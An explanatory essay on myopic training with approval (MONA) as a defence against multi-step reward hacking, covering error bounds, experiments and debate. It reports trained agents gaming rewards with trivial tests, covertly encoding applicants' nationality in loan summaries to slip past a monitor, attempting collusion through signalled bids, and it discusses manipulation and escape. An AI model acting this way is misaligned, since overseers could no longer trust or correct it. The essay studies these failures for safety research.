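A hack can be longer than the planning window. In the 2.5 version of the task, the agent that replans after every step reworks because it intends to patch, and the tampering comes within its two-step reach only at Second, so it carries out a three-step hack with $k = 2$. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can stumble into a long hack when the setup happens to pay off within the window. They consider this much less dangerous than searching for the hack, and think it unlikely in practice because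 hacks that look good are hard to find without planning. I would add that a longer window gives the agent more time to arrange the state that the overseer will judge at the window's end.

*Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) extends the k-step limit to planners that have slightly wrong models of both the environment and its rewards. As the window grows, errors about what the environment will do next matter more and errors in the forecast matter less. Reward errors of up to $\alpha$ still add $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the window, as in the one-step limit, because the formula assumes the worst at every step from the start. A hack involves a large reward error in a few states, so $\alpha$ is large and the limit is useless at every $k$, even though the window affects whether the agent learns to reach those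 states.

Optimizing over more steps therefore gives more protection from forecast errors but increases exposure to reward errors. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$ and the designers will accept a loss of at most 3 in measured reward. If the agent finishes its plans, the k-step bound gives the shortest window that guarantees this limit.

| Forecast error $\varepsilon$ | Shortest window $k$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
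| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 4 | 26 |

With an error of 1, the agent needs to optimize over a window of 10 steps, so it can learn any hack that pays off within that window. Farquhar and colleagues found that the more boxes the agent needed to block the camera in their gridworld, the longer the window could be without the agent learning to hack. In a real task nobody knows how long the shortest hack is, so they recommend a conservative guess.

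### Making each action larger

Designers can get much the same effect by leaving $k$ at 1 and letting the agent do more in one action. If an action covers ten of the old steps, a 100-step task has ten steps and the agent uses nine forecasts, as with $k = 10$. In the software task, an action that combines reworking and redesigning leads to Third and gets a rating of 2, so the agent delivers now instead. An action that also includes the thorough finish earns a reward of 10 immediately, and even a fully myopic agent chooses it. If that reward comes from tampering, the tampering is now a single-step hack, which myopic optimization does not prevent.

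Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a series of steps is harder for an overseer to evaluate than a single step of the same length, because each response from the environment can send the agent in a different direction. They count a step as ending when the environment returns a reward or a response that the agent could react to. An overseer can read a whole program before rating it, but if the agent writes the program piece by piece, the overseer has to imagine how it would react to each error message.

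However, Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping a step safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. That may allow quite long steps for a weak agent, but they expect the limit may be tight for a strongly superhuman one, and they don't know where it lies.

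## What have experiments with imperfect forecasts found?

The bounds describe the worst an inaccurate forecast can do, and experiments show how agents perform with one in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on the programming task and the box-pushing grid described earlier, and on a loan-approval task. In each environment, they trained one agent with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with myopic optimization, using the same rewards for both. The two methods differed only in whether they passed credit for later rewards back to earlier steps, so any difference in behaviour must come from that.

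### Writing tests, then code

In the programming task, the agent wrote both the code for each problem and ten tests to check it. Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, and 1,149 short Python problems. A second copy of the model, kept fixed during training, scored each test. A test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected answer correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The average score was the main part of the approval reward. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character.

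Gemini could already solve such problems well, so training had little to improve. The researchers therefore told the model in its instructions that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected exploration and learning.

The researchers ran each kind of training ten times with different random seeds. The ordinary agent earned more measured reward than the myopic agent, but its code was worse and did worse on reliable held-out tests.

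After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents made fewer obvious mistakes. By about step 500, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, all ten of its tests used the numbers 1 to 5, already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The myopic agent called Python's sorting function. Leaving out that function shortens the code by eight characters, which adds 0.016 to the reward. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on code that returned a constant.

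The approval reward in this task is a poor forecast, because it rates ten copies of a trivial test as highly as ten varied ones. The myopic agent probably did well anyway because the tests it wrote before training were already mostly correct, if somewhat narrow. Myopic training gives an agent no incentive to switch between sets of tests with the same rating, so it can keep its old habits, even if it started out writing trivial tests.

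The length penalty also affected the result. It rewarded the ordinary agent for simplifying its tests until a few characters of code could pass them, but it discouraged both agents from hard-coding the answers to ten varied tests, which is a single-step hack.

### Deciding on loans

In Loan Applications, the model reads an application for a $5,000 loan, writes a summary of the relevant facts, and then accepts or rejects the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that comparing income with expenses gave the right answer in 70 percent of cases, while nationality always gave it, because the right answer was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one.

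A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, while an agent that used it could average 1. For the approval reward, another copy of the model read each summary and deducted up to 1 if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality.

Across five runs each, the myopic agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agent clearly higher. The average deduction was below 0.002 for both agents, so the ordinary agent was using nationality in a way the monitor missed. To confirm this, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the right answer. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the myopic agent's hardly changed.

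The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one pair of applications, both applicants had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The agent described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio for the Welsh applicant and as very little disposable income for the English applicant.

To test how much this strategy depended on the agent's own second step, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let it decide. Early in training, the copy scored nearly as well as the agent, so the slanted tone must have worked on any copy of the model. Later, the agent's lead grew. The researchers interpret this as the two steps learning to coordinate, with the agent becoming better than the copy at reading the hints in its own summaries.

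The experiment clearly shows what passing credit back in time can do, but it provides little evidence about forecasts. The monitor gave almost every summary the same rating, so the approval reward hardly influenced the myopic agent. The bounds would also count the myopic agent's result as a loss of 0.6 relative to a perfect score, although that gap comes from ignoring nationality.

### An accurate forecast that brought hacking back

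Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more accurate forecast on the loan task. For each summary, they had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the reward for that decision as the approval reward. They still trained the agent myopically, and it could not coordinate with its later step because the frozen copy made the decision.

The agent quickly learned to hack anyway. It slanted its summaries so that the frozen copy made the right decision without being told the applicant's nationality. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, the agent's score dropped, as it had under ordinary training. This did not happen when a language model rated the summaries directly.

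The policy improvement theorem predicts this result. The frozen copy is the base policy, and running it gives an unbiased estimate of the reward that follows each summary. An agent that maximizes this estimate should do at least as well as the base policy on measured reward, and in this task it could do better by covertly conveying the nationality. The forecast failed as a safeguard because it accurately predicted the wrong reward. This is why forecasts based on outcomes bring training closer to ordinary reinforcement learning.

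### How much the language-model tests cover

Ordinary training doesn't always lead to a hack. Farquhar and colleagues describe an environment they left out of their main results, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent earned the difference between its spending limit and the price it paid, and each had the higher limit in half of the auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, but it didn't.

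The agents tried to collude, some by telling each other their limits and some by signalling them through the size of their first bid, with 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. Their rewards rose when they did this, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as the myopically trained agents did. The researchers attribute this to the learning setup, which had longer episodes and two agents learning at once. Myopic training has no hacking to prevent in a task like this, so comparing the two methods would show no safety benefit.

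*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews ways of limiting how hard an AI system optimizes and notes that most are untested in frontier systems, with myopic training with approval as the notable exception. It cites the MONA experiments, which used language models only in two-step tasks, where the agent relies on a single forecast. They therefore can't show whether forecast errors add up over a long task, which is the main concern in the bounds.

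Farquhar and colleagues also didn't measure how far the ratings in these tasks were from the true values, so the results don't link the size of a forecast error to lost performance. They studied that link in the box-pushing grid, where they could set the error themselves.

### Adding noise to an exact forecast

The box-pushing task, Camera Dropbox, has a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes, a hole in the bottom left corner and a camera that looks along the bottom row. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The intended behaviour is to push in one box, and the hack is to block the camera and push in both.

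Farquhar and colleagues built a forecast from a second reward that gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They computed the best policy for this reward and used that policy's state values as the approval. To imitate overseers of different quality, they added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.

The researchers used an exact planning method, so the agent maximized its objective perfectly. They varied the optimization horizon from 1 step to the full 50. For each horizon, they recorded how often the agent pushed in zero, one or two boxes, depending on where it started.

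With an exact forecast, the fully myopic agent never learned to hack, and hacking became more likely as the horizon grew. With a noisy forecast, the myopic agent was less consistent in doing what the designers wanted, and it needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, there was still a horizon at which the agent performed well and did not hack.

An agent given no forecast at all needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than an agent with a very noisy forecast. This is probably because a forecast of zero everywhere gives the agent no reason to prefer any particular state, while random noise overrates some of the states in which a box blocks the camera.

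Grids of up to 7 by 7 squares gave similar results, although agents needed a longer horizon to learn either the intended behaviour or the hack. The researchers also trained neural networks on the task by trial and error, using the exact forecast for the myopic agents. On average over ten runs of each kind, the ordinary agents learned to block the camera and the myopic agents learned to push in one box. In the first version of the paper, however, Farquhar and colleagues report that one of three ordinary runs never found the hack.

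Myopic training could have avoided the hack only because its agents never came across it. To rule this out, the researchers started a myopic agent from a policy that always hacked. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch needed.

### Comparing the noise with the bounds

The bounds use the largest forecast error, but normally distributed noise has no largest value. If we treat one standard deviation as the largest error, the one-step bound for 50 steps is $2 \times 49 \times 0.3 = 29.4$ at the lowest noise level, although the agent can never earn more than 2. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.05, the error would have to be about 0.0005, or about 600 times smaller. The bound therefore can't predict how well any of these agents will do.

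Action gaps are more informative. If the agent has time to spare, moving away from the goal wastes two steps and lowers the return by 0.02. A mistake that makes success impossible, such as pushing the last usable box into the wrong corner, lowers it by about 1. If the noise is independent from state to state, we can calculate how often the forecast ranks the better of two moves first.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Better move ranked first when the gap is 0.02 | Better move ranked first when the gap is 1 |
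|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 52% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 51% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 51% | 78% |

At a noise level of 0.3, a fully myopic agent chooses almost at random between moves that differ little in value, but it still avoids nearly all the fatal ones. At 0.9, it chooses wrongly in about one in five comparisons between a fatal move and a safe one, and it may face several such comparisons in 50 steps. This fits the finding that noisier forecasts made the myopic agent less reliable. Small mistakes can also add up, since an agent that keeps wasting steps at 0.02 each may run out of time and lose the whole reward.

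A longer horizon helped, as the k-step bound predicts, but by more than the bound guarantees. With a horizon of 25, the agent uses one forecast in 50 steps. If that forecast can be off by 0.9, the bound allows a loss of up to 1.8, almost everything the agent could earn. At this noise level, the bound becomes useful only when the horizon covers the whole task, and the agent is then free to hack. Yet Farquhar and colleagues found horizons at which agents with very noisy forecasts did well without hacking. On such a small grid, a fairly short horizon may be enough to reach the reward for the first box.

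This is only a rough test of the k-step bound. The researchers' formula for longer horizons uses a single forecast, at the end of the window. But they describe their program as adding the forecast to the reward and then planning over several steps. Taken literally, that would count a forecast, and its noise, at every step.

As in the loan task, the bounds count the intended behaviour as a loss. The loss here is about 1 because the hack earns the reward for a second box.

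The noise experiments also don't test consistent mistakes. Random noise doesn't consistently favor blocking the camera, but a human overseer might approve whenever a box moves toward the bottom row. Such an overseer could rank most moves correctly and still steer the agent toward the hack.

### Forecasts learned from examples

In practice, the forecasts will often come from a model trained on examples. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox by training two simple classifiers on moves sampled from past episodes. One estimated the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would lead to a hack. The approval reward was the first probability minus the second.

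Heath compared the results with two reference runs, taken from data that the MONA researchers had released.

| | Ordinary training | Myopic, exact forecast | Myopic, best learned forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 0.7% | 0.1% | about 88% |

The agent with the learned forecast never hacked, but it rarely did anything useful. Its average return was −0.363, close to the −0.5 that an agent gets by wandering until time runs out.

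It isn't clear whether the forecast or the short training was to blame. An agent that fails uses all 50 steps of an episode, so 1,536 steps allow only about 30 failed attempts, whereas the reference runs had time for at least 20,000 episodes. Heath trained for 768 to 3,072 steps, mostly with a single random seed, and acknowledges that longer training could produce either better performance or hacking. Heath adds that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

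A fair comparison would train an agent with the exact forecast for the same 1,536 steps. If that agent also failed nearly 90 percent of the time, the learned forecast would not be the main problem. If it did well, the difference between the two agents would show how much errors in the learned forecast reduced performance.

Even if the learned forecast worked well, the second classifier would still need examples labelled as hacks. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for situations in which the overseer can't recognize hacks, so nobody could supply those labels.

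## Can the agent outperform its overseer?

An agent can do the task better than its overseer, but it has trouble going beyond what the overseer can foresee. Doing a task well and foreseeing which actions will work are different abilities. For example, an editor who can't write a good novel may still reliably pick the better of two drafts.

In the software task, the overseer's usual behavior earns 3 from Start, while an agent that maximizes the overseer's forecasts earns 4. MONA's guarantee of doing at least as well as an expert depends on this difference between what an overseer does and what it foresees. But the agent still doesn't take the route from Start that earns 10, because the overseer rates redesigning at only 2.

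### Once an agent maximizes the forecast, more ability earns nothing

Suppose two agents train on the same forecasts, and one of them is far more intelligent than the overseer. If both fully maximize the forecast, they take the same action in every state, except where actions tie for the highest rating. If the more intelligent agent knows that the highest-rated action is a mistake, avoiding it lowers the agent's reward, and training pushes the agent back toward the mistake.

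The argument is sound, but full maximization is hard to achieve. At Start the agent has only two actions, whereas an agent that writes an email chooses among more possible texts than anyone could rate, and it won't find the one that the overseer would rate highest. As the agent becomes more able, it will therefore keep finding higher-rated texts for a long time.

The agent can also outperform its overseer when several actions tie for the highest rating. Training then doesn't reinforce one of these actions over another, so the agent's existing habits determine which it takes, as they probably did in MONA's programming task.

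The agent can judge more reliably than the person whose ratings trained it. Suppose an overseer picks the better of two actions 70 percent of the time, and the mistakes are random. An agent that learns the majority view from 25 comparisons of the same pair picks the better action about 98 percent of the time. Averaging more ratings doesn't reduce a consistent misjudgment.

### The most that one step can gain

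By the performance difference lemma, the gain from a new policy is the effective horizon times the average advantage of its actions. Let $A_{\max}$ be the largest advantage that any action has over the base policy in any state. The new policy's average advantage cannot be larger than this, so

$$V^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) \;\le\; \frac{A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For a task of $H$ undiscounted steps, the limit is $H A_{\max}$. It doesn't depend on forecast errors, because the lemma uses true advantages, so the agent can't exceed it even when an error happens to help.

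Some tasks reach this limit. Suppose a machine earns 1 per day when run hard and has a 50 percent chance of surviving to the next day. When run gently, it earns 0.5 per day and has a 90 percent chance of surviving. The overseer always runs it hard, so a working machine is worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. The exact forecast for running it gently for one day and hard afterward is $0.5 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.3$. A gentle day therefore has an advantage of 0.3, so the agent runs the machine gently every day. The machine then lasts ten days on average and earns 5 in total. The gain of 3 over the overseer equals the advantage of 0.3 times the ten days.

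In the software task, the limit is much higher than the actual gain. The largest advantage is 8 and the task has three steps, so the limit is 24, but the greedy agent gains only 1.

The derivation does not assume that the new policy is greedy, so the limit applies to every policy, including the best one. It therefore cannot show that a single step gains less than ordinary reinforcement learning would, but it does show when no method can gain much. If no action in a 100-step task is more than 0.001 better than what the overseer would do, no agent can beat the overseer by more than 0.1.

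One step of policy improvement can also reach the best possible policy. Suppose an agent answers 50 customers, no answer affects the later ones, and a careful answer is worth 1 more than the overseer's usual one. The greedy agent gives the careful answer every time and gains the full 50 over the task. A single step can fall short when some decisions depend on each other.

### Gains that need several changes together

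To earn 10 in the software task, the agent must depart from the overseer's habit twice after reworking, by redesigning at Second and finishing thoroughly at Third. If it only redesigns, it follows the habit at Third and finishes quickly, and the total drops from 3 to 2. If it only plans to finish thoroughly, it still patches at Second, never reaches Third, and earns 3 as before. The overseer forecasts the value of each change as if the agent will follow the habit afterward, so no rating includes the value of making both.

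A greedy agent never takes an action with a lower forecast value than following the base policy. With exact forecasts, it therefore cannot follow a plan that includes a step with negative advantage, however large the eventual reward.

This rule excludes the plan whether the 10 comes from excellent work or from tampering with the client's acceptance test. A brilliant long-range plan can have the same structure as a multi-step reward hack, and an overseer who cannot tell them apart cannot allow one and exclude the other. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Their method keeps the agent inside that area, and better oversight makes the area larger.

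Experts first took AlphaGo's Move 37 for a blunder. An expert could have underrated the move for two reasons. Suppose the expert thought that the usual move won 50 percent of games from that position and Move 37 won 45 percent. The expert may have misjudged the position, in which case longer study could have corrected the rating. But the 45 percent could also have been accurate for games that the expert went on to finish, because a move that prepares something far ahead is worth little to a player who won't follow it up. In that case, more study would not raise the rating, and the forecast would have to assume a stronger player for the rest of the game.

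Strong players came to understand Move 37 after the game, but by then they had seen how the game went. So we can't tell from this example whether a patient overseer could have approved the move beforehand.

An agent can still come upon a brilliant plan or a hack if every step toward it happens to look at least as good to the overseer as the alternatives.

### Ways past the overseer's own performance

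Recognizing a good action is usually easier than thinking of one. An agent that considers many options and takes the one its overseer would rate highest can therefore do much better than the overseer working alone.

As a rough example, suppose the true values of the possible actions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average true value of the highest-rated of several randomly drawn actions. "Noisy ratings" contain random errors that vary as much as the true values do, so the overseer ranks a random pair of actions correctly 75 percent of the time.

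| Actions considered | True value of the choice, exact ratings | True value of the choice, noisy ratings | Noisy rating of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 5.45 |

An overseer who thinks of three actions and judges them perfectly gets 0.85. An agent that searches 100 actions using noisy ratings gets 1.77, because its wider search more than makes up for the noise.

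In the last column, though, half of the winning rating is error. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the true value keeps rising as the agent searches more. If instead a few bad actions get enormous ratings, perhaps because they are very persuasive, a wider search makes the agent more likely to find one.

The agent can also think in ways the overseer could not follow, as long as the result makes sense. Steven Byrnes describes an extreme case in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), which discusses the same idea under an older name. An AI brainstorms for five hours without contact with the outside world, then proposes sending an email. The overseer rates the email without seeing the brainstorming. Training still rewards skillful thinking within the step, because it leads to better emails.

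Explanations let the agent pass some of its knowledge to the overseer. If the agent at Second explains convincingly that it will finish thoroughly, the overseer's rating for redesigning rises from 2 to 10. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that they can make single-step hacking more likely. Byrnes expects the explanations to become more elaborate under training and gradually turn into manipulation, or into disinformation where overseers can't check them. He considers this much less dangerous than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape.

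An agent can also outperform its overseer by being faster. An overseer may spend a week studying one action during training, and the trained agent can then apply similar judgment in seconds. The agent can therefore outperform the overseer on an ordinary working day, even if its judgment is never better than the overseer's best.

Designers can also make each action larger, which shows the overseer more of the plan at once but leaves more room for single-step hacks. The overseer's foresight can improve too, with help from other AI systems or through repeated rounds of forecasting and training.

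The language-model experiments provide a little evidence that an agent can outperform an overseer of equal ability. In the loan task, the agent and the monitor that rated its summaries started out as the same model, and the agent's decisions still improved under myopic training. But part of its reward depended on whether each decision was right, so the improvement did not come from the monitor's judgment alone. Farquhar and colleagues did not compare the agent with the obvious alternative of having the rating model score several candidate actions and take the best.

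### How large one-step gains have been

The policy improvement theorem guarantees an improvement but doesn't specify its size. Tesauro and Galperin (1996) made an early measurement of that size in backgammon, in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*. They took an existing player and estimated the value of each legal move by simulating many games in which that player made all later moves, then chose the move with the best average result. This is one greedy step over nearly exact forecasts, with the existing player as the base policy.

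The simulations took a lot of computing because a typical position has about 20 legal moves, and good candidates often differ by only 0.01 points per game. Separating them takes around 10,000 simulated games per move. Tesauro and Galperin reduced the work by dropping hopeless candidates early, and they ran the remaining simulations on IBM supercomputers. They measured each player's average loss per move on about 800 test positions, and estimated that the world's best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move.

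| Base player | Loss per move | Loss after one step | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 times |
| Network at beginner level | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 times |
| Weak intermediate network | 0.0400 | 0.0124 | 3.2 times |
| Stronger simple network | 0.0291 | 0.0075 | 3.9 times |
| Small version of TD-Gammon | 0.0152 | 0.0032 | 4.8 times |
| TD-Gammon | 0.0120 | 0.0018 | 6.6 times |

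TD-Gammon, Tesauro's neural network, had learned by playing against itself and played at a strong advanced level. In direct matches, the beginner-level network lost to TD-Gammon by 0.65 points per game. After one step of improvement, the beginner-level network lost by only 0.02, so the two were about equal. The two strongest base players were too slow to simulate whole games, so their simulations stopped after 7 or 11 moves and used the network's own estimate of the position. Tesauro and Galperin advise some suspicion about the last row because TD-Gammon also produced the data used to grade the moves.

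The size of the gains surprised the researchers. Loss per move tended to fall by a larger factor for stronger base players. One step of improvement cut random play's loss by a factor of 2.5, but it still lost about twice as much per move as the beginner-level network did before any improvement. One step builds on the base policy's existing skill, so a very poor base policy remains poor.

These results come from nearly the best case for a forecast, because simulated games give accurate values and the rules define winning perfectly. Myopic training with approval excludes forecasts based on outcomes by design, because the same kind of simulation brought hacking back in the loan task.

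In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Dimitri Bertsekas explains such large gains by showing that one-step lookahead amounts to a step of Newton's method. To solve an equation, each step of Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solves the simpler equation that results. When the guess is close enough, a single step gets very near the solution.

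The machine example shows how this works. The optimal value $V$ of a working machine satisfies

$$V = \max(1 + 0.5V,\; 0.5 + 0.9V).$$

At the overseer's forecast of 2, the second expression is larger, so it is the tangent. Solving $V = 0.5 + 0.9V$ gives 5, the value of running the machine gently. A forecast of 2 therefore produces an agent that earns 5, the most possible. Any forecast above 1.25 would do the same. Below 1.25, the first expression is larger, so the agent runs the machine hard and earns 2.

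So a forecast can be far from the optimal value and still lead to excellent behavior, if it falls on the right side of a threshold. *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that there seems to be no general rule for choosing a good starting point for Newton's method, and that the evidence for the simulation approach is mainly experimental. Rawat adds that improvement is no longer guaranteed if the forecast isn't the value of any actual policy. The Newton argument therefore gives an overseer reason to hope for large gains, but no way to predict them.

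Research on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out, directly compares zero, one and many steps of policy improvement. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) estimated the action values of the policy that made the recordings, then improved on that policy once, with a penalty for straying too far from it. They compared this with methods that estimate the new policy's values and improve again, either in a few complete rounds or in many tiny alternating ones. The table gives scores for simulated walking and running robots, where 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert behavior.

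| Robot and source of recordings | Copying | One step | A few steps | Many small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, partly trained policy | 42.1 | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker, partly trained policy | 70.2 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 49.8 | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Half-cheetah, random policy | 2.2 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker, random policy | 0.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
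| Hopper, random policy | 2.6 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

With a reasonable base policy, one step of improvement beat copying by 13 to 34 points. It also beat repeated improvement, which tended to exploit errors in its own estimates. With a random base policy, one step gained only about 5 points, and repeated improvement did better on two of the three robots. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed recordings from the random and partly trained policies for the half-cheetah, one step did better than repeated improvement even with surprisingly few recordings from the partly trained policy.

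Goo and Niekum (2021) reached a similar result in *You Only Evaluate Once* with a method that estimates values only once. They intended it as a baseline that better methods should beat, but it was competitive on part of the same benchmark.

These comparisons used algorithms from 2021, and their forecasts came from recorded outcomes rather than an overseer's judgment. But they show that a single step often achieves a large part of the available improvement when the base policy is decent, as it is when the overseer is already competent at the task.

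### Is the cap too low to be useful?

In his 2014 proposal, Christiano accepted that whichever is less capable, the agent or its overseer, limits the quality of the agent's decisions, because the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both. A chess program built this way would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, whether or not they are. If an agent turns out smarter than its overseer expected, it wastes some of its intelligence, but Christiano thought designers could fix this by trial and error.

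"Ability" here has to mean foresight, since the software agent already outperforms its overseer. In later work on reward design, Christiano likewise concluded that an agent relying on a human's predictions will reason about long-term consequences no better than a human, so he looked for another way to strengthen the overseer's reasoning.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training demands too much of the supervisor for an unclear benefit. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a supervisor only has to recognize good outcomes, and the agent works out which actions led to them. Under myopic training, the supervisor has to predict every mechanism the agent should learn to use, and so may need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent. Ngo estimated that AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if people had needed to understand the advantages of its moves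 before training it to make them. The difficulty arises even when an agent sends an ordinary email, because a myopic trainer has to judge the email immediately, whereas an ordinary trainer can wait and reward the reply it brings.

Ngo also argued that the two kinds of training don't differ in what they can encourage. For any table of ratings $M(s,a)$, the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

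leads an ordinary far-sighted agent to the same choices. With the overseer's ratings from the software task, delivering, patching and the two finishes keep their usual rewards, and reworking still pays 0. Redesigning, however, now costs 8, which is its rating of 2 minus the 10 available at Third. The long route therefore earns 0 − 8 + 10 = 2, reworking and patching earns 3, and the agent delivers for 4, just as before.

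The equivalence is correct, but the converted reward isn't the one the client pays. Only someone who already has the overseer's forecasts can calculate the penalty of 8. Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of *MONA*, replied that forecasts already assign credit to actions, so converting them back into a reward only forces the agent to work out that credit again. His main defense was that small errors in an ordinary reward can make catastrophic behavior worthwhile, while small errors in approval are unlikely to, because a human would have to approve of the catastrophic steps. He gave the example of a boat-racing program that went in circles to collect points, which no human rating its moves would have approved.

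Ngo's original argument also included a dilemma for the supervisor, who must predict the agent's later steps in detail to train a capable agent. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. If the supervisor foresees the later paragraphs well enough to judge the first one, the propaganda may sway the supervisor. If the supervisor can't foresee that much detail, they also couldn't reward an agent for making the right bolts months before a rocket is assembled.

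This argument assumes that rating an action takes a detailed picture of what follows. An overseer can often rank the actions in one state with much less detail, as when an engineer prefers tested bolts to untested ones without imagining the finished rocket. But when the better choice depends on later details, the overseer can't rank the actions, and the agent gains nothing from knowing which action is better. The size of the handicap depends on how common such choices are.

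Byrnes thinks good proposals that an overseer struggles to recognize are very common in serious projects. He imagines an AI that is designing an airplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The proposal may be excellent, but the overseer has to pick it out from perhaps a million similar-looking proposals that wouldn't advance the project. An overseer who lacks the understanding the AI has built up might have to redo much of the project to identify it.

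Steps taken to learn something pose a special problem because their value depends on what the agent already knows. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI asks to buy a \$225 document on laser safety to settle a question. Suppose the answer is worth \$1,000 to an agent that lacks it and nothing to one that has it. If the overseer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agent lacks the answer, the rating is \$275, and the agent buys the document even when it already knows the answer. At 10 percent, the rating is −\$125, and the agent never buys the document, even when it needs to. In both cases, the agent's own uncertainty does not affect the decision.

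Byrnes doubts that an AI trained this way could accomplish anything significant. He assumes a future system that learns much as a human brain does over a lifetime, and he warns that readers who expect something closer to language models may reach a different conclusion. He also worries that he has missed good answers to his objections.

Shah offers a partial answer for agents that operate a computer. The overseer can see everything the agent has done so far, which supplies some of the missing context. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the aim is to book a table, it can favor going back in its next rating. Shah expects an agent trained this way to be somewhat inefficient but useful. This answer covers mistakes that are easy to undo, but the airplane project involves many choices whose effects appear late.

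For harder tasks, Shah relies on overseers stronger than the agent, such as a human with AI assistants or two AI systems that debate in front of a judge. The agent could then far exceed any human while remaining weaker than its overseer, and it would be much faster and cheaper to run. Shah conceded that if designers want an agent more intelligent than its overseer, myopic training probably has little advantage over ordinary training. Ngo was more interested in adding some myopic supervision to a largely ordinary training process.

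Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method will almost by definition get less measured reward than ordinary training. They think this loss is worthwhile only when designers can trust neither the measured outcomes nor their own ability to evaluate the agent's steps, which they expect to happen with systems far stronger than those of early 2025. They would also accept it for a weaker system if its designers can't tolerate even rare disguised failures of some safety property and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They warn that training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

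## What happens when the forecast is updated and the step is repeated?

After one step, the software agent earns 4 from Start, because the overseer's forecasts assume a quick finish at Third that the trained agent would no longer choose. The overseer can forecast again, assuming that the newest agent will take the remaining actions, and train the agent on the new forecasts. The repeated process alternates between forecasting and greedy improvement. Textbooks call it policy iteration when the forecasts are exact and approximate policy iteration when they aren't.

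| Round | Forecast assumes | Start | Second | Third | Value from Start, Second, Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (overseer's habit) | rework | patch | quick finish | 3, 3, 2 |
| 1 | the habit | deliver now | patch | thorough finish | 4, 3, 10 |
| 2 | the round 1 agent | deliver now | redesign | thorough finish | 4, 10, 10 |
| 3 | the round 2 agent | rework | redesign | thorough finish | 10, 10, 10 |

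In round 2, the forecast for redesigning rises from 2 to 10, so the agent switches to redesigning at Second. It still delivers at Start, so the return from Start stays at 4. A team that tracks only that return sees 3, 4, 4, 10 and might well give up after the second 4.

Each round moves credit for the 10 back one decision. With exact forecasts, an agent after $n$ rounds does at least as well from every state as one that plans $n$ steps ahead and then relies on the original forecast. In each round, the agent earns at least the highest forecast among its available actions, so each round adds at least one step of planning.

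Round 2 also depends on a forecast for Third, a state the round 1 agent never reaches from Start. An overseer who learns about the agent only by watching complete projects sees it deliver every time, and the loop stalls at 4. To avoid this, trainers have to start some runs at Second and Third, or the overseer has to find out some other way how the agent would finish from those states.

### How errors build up over many rounds

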